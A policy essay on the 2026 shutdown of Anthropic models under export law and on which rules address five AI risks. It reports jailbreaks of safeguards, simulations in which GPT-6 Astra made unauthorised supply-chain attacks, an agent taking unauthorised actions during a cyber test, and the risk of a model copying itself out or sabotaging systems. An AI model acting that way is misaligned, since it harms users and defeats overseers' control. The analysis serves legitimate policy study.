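For a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers only releases of technology or source code and expressly excludes object code (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*). Whether the rule applies therefore depends on whether letting someone use a model releases the technology inside it.

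Past practice suggests that it does not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. The House seems to have thought the department lacked this power, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act to grant it.

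Commerce's best argument may be that distillation lets part of a model's ability leave the country through its answers. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with much effort, yet the rule still excludes object code. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on asking a single question.

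The strength of the government's legal case depends on what it was trying to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** This is the easiest control to defend, because the weights are the technology itself. It would not have affected customers, who never receive them. It would have kept the weights from employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, perhaps including some who were needed to repair the safeguards.
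- **Particular outputs.** An answer that explains how to build software for a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, and the user who reads it has plainly received it. Anthropic could have complied by blocking such answers while continuing to serve foreigners. But the letter did not single out any outputs.
- **All access.** This is what Lutnick restricted. Since most answers contain nothing dangerous, he would have to defend the order as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the rest.

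The defence of a ban on all access therefore depends on both the disputed facts about the jailbreak and the meaning of "export".

### The lawsuit and the limits on GPT-5.6

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before the order, so Legion can't have depended on it for long unless it had early access.

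Legion's legal arguments did not depend on how long it had been a customer. It argued that the order exceeded every statute that might support it, including the emergency-powers law, which exempts informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February 2026 in a case where that doctrine was central.

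No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The order had lasted 18 days, and courts seldom decide contested questions that fast. The government could send a similar letter to another developer without having to overcome an adverse ruling.

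OpenAI's next model faced restrictions without any known letter. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a preview. The Next Web (2026) reported that the administration approved the customers one by one. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks. It also said such reviews were not sustainable.

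OpenAI formally had a choice, since the executive order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licence. But its main competitor had just lost two products overnight. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. The limits on GPT-5.6 were better designed in one respect, because they applied before general release, when the public did not yet rely on the model.

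### Attackers, defenders and customers

The order took effect in under seven hours. One company controlled the servers and obeyed, so officials didn't have to find any copies or inspect any data centre. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same order three days later would not have stopped downloaded copies from working. The shutdown was also reversible, so Anthropic could repair the safeguards and put the same model back into service.

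The shutdown was fast but imprecise. Lutnick's letter concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too. R Street points out that online services don't normally ask about nationality, that a user can disguise a location with cheap software, and that an American could forward the answers abroad. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted the models off for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was available. Axios reported that an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own systems were stronger, which supports that reading.

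It is hard to say how much the shutdown hindered attackers. Krikorian cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. That difference is not meaningful with so few attempts. But Mythos Preview was an older model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. The shutdown hindered attackers only if they could otherwise have got past Fable 5's safeguards or obtained a Mythos 5 account.

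Defenders lost tools in the shutdown. Roughly 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing, and more than 80 security leaders signed a letter that called the shutdown reckless. However, the best figures on what defenders gain from such models come from the older model, Mythos Preview. Firefox's developers fixed 271 bugs that it had found in a single release of the browser. Some Glasswing members apparently still had access to Mythos Preview in the week after the order, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. As long as they kept it, they lost only the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Defenders outside the programme lost Fable 5 and had to go back to weaker models.

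The order also burdened Anthropic's foreign staff, who needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, say that such a ban locks out most engineers at American laboratories, because up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, and the order didn't apply to them.

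The order named only Anthropic, which was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. The government may have had a technical reason to single out Anthropic, which had just released what it described as the strongest hacking model. But the government's stated concern was a jailbreak, and Anthropic had shown that other companies' models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. Without a published test, officials could not demonstrate that they would have treated another developer the same way.

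### Whether customers moved to open weights

Rivals quickly used the shutdown in their advertising. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any business anywhere could run on its own hardware. Sakana, a Japanese company, offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but training a large model takes much longer than a day, so at least some of these releases must have been in preparation before the order.

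Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of the traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the use among top models in 2026. This large shift happened over more than a year and had many possible causes, including price. They don't compare traffic just before the order with traffic just after it, so their figures can't show that the shutdown led anyone to switch models.

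A fair comparison would follow the same customers through June and July, separate American from foreign ones, and allow for the appeal of GLM-5.2, which came out at almost the same time. It would still miss companies that began moving to a private copy but took months to finish. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington, which is evidence of lost trust but doesn't yet show that customers left.

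### The same power with a published standard

Some of the trouble came from the way the government acted. Anthropic could not know before 12 June which safeguards would be good enough, and it had no independent body to hear its evidence that weaker models did the same things. Its customers got no notice. A law could correct these faults and still let the government stop a model.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. The government could dispute those scores, but both sides would then have to produce evidence. The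 scale would need an outside check, since the companies writing it all benefit from low scores.

Rasser proposes matching the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a repair and closer monitoring, and a more serious one might require limits on who can use the model. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. An independent agency would have 72 hours to check the claimed threat before imposing a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published its reasons within 30 days. CAISI could not do this at its present size. According to Rasser, it has about 30 staff and has received some $30 million in total funding since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

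Export law could also allow for a general standard. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a temporary classification for newly controlled items to publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so that every developer could see whether its model was covered. BIS would still have to establish that remote use of a model is an export.

Even the best-drafted law would leave some difficulties. A provider that doesn't know who its users are can't exclude only the foreign ones, and checking the identity of hundreds of millions of people would take time and reduce their privacy. Customers who build on a hosted model would still lose it when the government found a real danger. Foreign governments would still have reason to want a copy that Washington couldn't switch off, although clear rules and a right of appeal might make them less anxious to get one.

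## Which target reaches which risk

The US government could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because every request went through Anthropic's servers. Most of the other harms that worry lawmakers don't depend on one company in that way, so the three kinds of rule need to be compared for each of the five risks.

This section assumes a strong but realistic form of each rule. The chip rule restricts chip exports and makes owners of large clusters report their clusters. The weights rule makes developers guard unpublished weights and pass a safety test before publishing any. The deployment rule requires anyone offering a model to the public to hold a licence, which the authority can suspend. The example model is hypothetical, and the section assumes it hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026.

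### A customer attacks a company's network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how much damage such a customer could do. It built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. In April, the best model had finished AISI's earlier, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts.

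The test somewhat overstated the models' abilities. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the most difficult class.

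AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A paying customer of a hosted model would have to get past them, but someone with stolen or downloaded weights could remove them. The result therefore applies more to stolen and downloaded weights than to hosted models.

A deployment rule suits this case best. The authority can test the model before release, and afterwards the provider can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Some evidence suggests that filters work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same tricks never worked on Claude models with safeguards. But the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a skilled attacker would try more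 than simple tricks.

The deployment rule would miss some customers who disguise their purpose or buy access through an unauthorised reseller. The authority would also have to work quickly. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it within about a week, and AISI published its results on 1 December.

A chip rule is almost useless here, because the customer needs no chips and the attack uses little computing power. A duty to guard the weights helps indirectly by keeping the model under the provider's control.

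### Criminals run a downloaded copy

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for security testers that directs AI agents against a network. Attackers combine these tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). One tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

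The NCSC found nothing new about the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and said the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools do search faster and more thoroughly, at low cost. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. So far, the danger is more frequent attacks of a familiar kind. The agency didn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so we can't tell from its report how many attacks a limit on publishing models would have prevented.

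Open models are also cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that one long test attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $85 with either of two older Claude models, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. With the example model, a 15.4-hour attack would cost about $440 at the $690 a day calculated earlier for four rented chips, if the private copy worked as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did. No chip rule now under discussion would stop someone from renting four chips.

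A rule on model weights can work only before publication, when a testing body such as CAISI can tell the developer to keep the weights private. It can prevent the harm entirely if the developer is American and no comparable model is available, but it doesn't affect Chinese releases or copies already in circulation. A deployment rule can make hosting companies refuse to serve the model, which inconveniences casual criminals but not those with their own copies.

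### A foreign state steals the weights

According to Computer Weekly, NCSC head Richard Horne said that three-quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on Britain's critical infrastructure could be traced to hostile states. This shows that capable states regularly attack well-defended targets. It is only indirect evidence about AI companies, since no one has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen model weights.

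Of the three rules, only security duties can prevent the theft. They have to apply from the first useful version of the model, which exists before training ends. A regulator would audit the developer's defences, and intelligence agencies would warn of particular threats. The rule would still not cover an employee who sold training methods, and nobody has shown that the strictest level of security works at a commercial AI company. Models like GPT-6.2 Astra probably make theft harder to prevent, because attackers can use them to probe a developer's network with less effort.

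If a state steals model weights, chip controls limit how many copies it can run, though a few would be enough for many kinds of espionage. A deployment licence has no effect on a thief, but the licensing authority could require good security before granting one.

A stolen model also loses value quickly. If an equally capable open model appears six months later, the thief has gained six months of early access. That could be decisive in a military crisis, but it is much less than permanent control of the technology.

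### A rival state trains its own model

Chip controls are the main way to influence a rival's training, because the rival can train a model without American weights or an American licence. The Commerce Department and allied governments enforce these controls before training starts, by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment. The controls miss smuggled chips, chips made in China and better training methods.

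China's developers are already close to the frontier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published its model's weights in November. Chip controls have therefore not prevented a rival from training a dangerous model, though they still limit how widely that rival can use one.

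Deployment rules can help a little because providers can detect and block distillation. A duty to guard weights does little in this case, but the precautions it requires may also keep some training methods secret.

### A developer runs the model before release

A company can get a lot of work out of a model without releasing it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that three of the manuscripts contained a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (*New Math from OpenAI*, 2026).

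The mathematics harmed nobody, but a company could just as easily ask an unreleased model to find flaws in 4,000 pieces of widely used software. A licence tied to public release would not apply to either job, because the company would not be offering customers anything. Publishing the manuscripts does not change this, because they were only the model's outputs.

Chip records would not reveal this kind of work either. If the example model spent a million tokens on each of 4,000 problems, eight chips could do the arithmetic in about three days. With 100 times as many tokens per problem, the developer's 10,000 chips would need less than six hours.

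Some of the risk comes from what a model does without instructions. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulations don't show how often this would happen in real work, but there may already have been a real case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the intrusion at Hugging Face as OpenAI's breach. OpenAI has said that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", which suggests that another OpenAI model was involved.

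Delaying a release can also prolong the internal risk. In August, OpenAI postponed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The delay gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards, but a company can keep using a model internally while the public release is on hold.

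Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. California's SB 53 comes closest to covering it, but the risk summaries it requires give nobody the power to stop a model. The European Union's advance notice requirement can alert officials before a model is released, but the EU's main duties, like China's rules, can leave out a model used only internally. The June export order restricted Anthropic's foreign staff but not its American staff.

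Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act deals with the problem most directly, by requiring tests before internal deployment.

A workable rule would have to say when internal use begins. Developers test many unfinished versions during training, and requiring approval for every version would delay the safety tests. The law could allow tests on isolated machines without approval, but require it before a model gets internet access, permission to change the company's software, or long tasks without supervision. Inspectors inside the company could check this from its logs, but would miss any work the company kept out of them.

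Securing weights helps here, because the limit on outgoing data that slows a thief would also slow a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. The limit would not keep the model from sabotaging the company's own systems, because that may take only a few lines of text.

### How long the lead over open models lasts

If published weights soon match a closed model, licensing the closed model only delays access to its dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's most recent estimate, from October 2026, puts that delay at six to seven months for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* bases the estimate on GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that scored highest on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

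The lag seems to be shorter for general ability. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. AISI's July study found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. These studies use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure in October doesn't mean the gap has widened since July.

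Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking implies that an open model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra will appear in May or June 2027, counting from Astra's launch. The general lag of four months would put it in March. Either date could be wrong by months because, as AISI warns, past lags don't show whether open developers will reproduce the unusually large advances that closed models made in 2026.

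Half a year is a large gap at the current pace of progress. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model six or seven months behind can complete cyber tasks only about 35 to 40 percent as long with the same reliability.

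Raschka's figures also support the objection that an American limit on publication would achieve little by itself. Amazon's best open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's. The delay would grow far more if Beijing kept models like Moonshot's private.

### Whether defenders can use the delay

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best evidence that limiting access to a model can help defenders. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and the trusted defenders with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues say this gave defenders a head start before attackers got similar models. OpenAI has tried something similar. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that, days after announcing Astra's delay, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer cyber restrictions.

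Software companies are also fixing more flaws. Horne said the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but the NCSC reported more attacks three weeks later.

However, finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. With these attacks, an attacker could read files and steal passwords from someone who merely loaded a web page.

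Mozilla could reduce this risk by publishing fixes only when the update is ready. Other delays are harder to shorten. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

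Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, was more hopeful, even after a wave of serious flaws in October. He took reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing software. That is plausible, but a strained system has less capacity for the next wave.

The NCSC's findings can support arguments for or against the value of a six-month delay. If good security practice prevents nearly all the attacks, six months is long enough for many organisations to protect themselves. But Horne complains that organisations have tolerated these weaknesses for far too long, so many of them could waste another six months. The delay is most useful for software that a few experts can repair and that updates itself, such as a browser. It helps less with hospital equipment, and hardly at all with biological weapons, because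 defences take years.

### Combining the rules

A government could apply all three rules to the same model. When the example developer buys or rents 10,000 chips, the regulator learns from the seller's records that a large training run is possible, and the developer then has to report its plans. The developer's duty to guard the weights begins during training. Evaluators test the model before staff give it wide access to the company's systems and again before release. The licence remains in force while the company hosts the model.

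Some of these measures make the others work better. A model used only inside a company may leave no public trace, but inspectors can use records of chip sales to decide which companies to visit. A licensing authority can withdraw a model only if nobody has stolen or published the weights, so its power depends on keeping them secure. Providers that block distillation make chip controls more effective, because a rival with few chips then gets less help from American models.

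Exempting open models can undo much of the protection that regulation provides. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but not open ones. If a mandatory licence had the same gap, a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights, after which neither the government nor anyone else could withdraw the model. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had a similar gap. A combined system would need to test models at least as strictly before their weights are published as before a hosted release.

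A strict licence for public release can also make internal use more attractive. If approval takes six months, the developer can spend that time using the model for its own research or trading, and will be further ahead of its customers and competitors when the model is released. The authority may know less about the model's faults, because no outside users will have found any. Testing before internal deployment would remove part of the developer's advantage.

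Safety testing can conflict with security. Before release, AISI examined a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, the version a thief would most want. In October, AISI described recent improvements to the security of its testing systems and the work that remained. It has also published an incident report about an agent that took unauthorised actions during a routine cyber test. Evaluators could work on the developer's own machines so that no copy of the weights leaves the company, but they would then rely on the company they were evaluating. Giving defenders early access creates a similar problem, because every additional account is another possible source of leaks.

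Chip controls may encourage developers to publish model weights. A Chinese developer without enough chips to serve customers around the world can publish its weights and let other companies run the model. Developers also have other reasons to publish, so the effect may be small. If the United States relaxed chip controls to discourage publication, China would also have more computing power for training.

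Records of large chip purchases may miss a small developer that trains a model cheaply or improves somebody else's published weights. The combined system would therefore need to require developers, however small, to submit any model with dangerous capabilities for testing. The authority might learn about such a model only after someone had published it.

### The fifteen results

A rule reaches a risk if it can prevent the harm directly. It helps if it makes the harm smaller or harder to cause, and misses if the harm can happen much as before.

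| Risk | Chip rule | Weights rule | Deployment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | Misses: the attacker needs no chips | Helps: private weights leave the provider in control | Reaches: the provider can filter requests and close accounts, though disguised misuse may get through |
| Misuse of downloaded weights | Misses: a small group needs only a few chips | Reaches: a test can stop publication, but not abroad or after the file is out | Helps: hosting companies can refuse to run the model, but private copies still work |
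| Theft of weights by a state | Helps: fewer chips mean fewer running copies | Reaches: good security can prevent the theft, though the strictest level is unproven | Misses: a thief needs no licence |
| A rival state training its own model | Reaches: scarce chips limit training and use, but have not stopped either | Misses: the rival makes its own weights | Helps: providers can block distillation |
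| Harm from a model before release | Helps: chip records show which companies to inspect | Helps: security makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Misses: the company is not offering the model to the public; a rule that also covered internal use would reach it |
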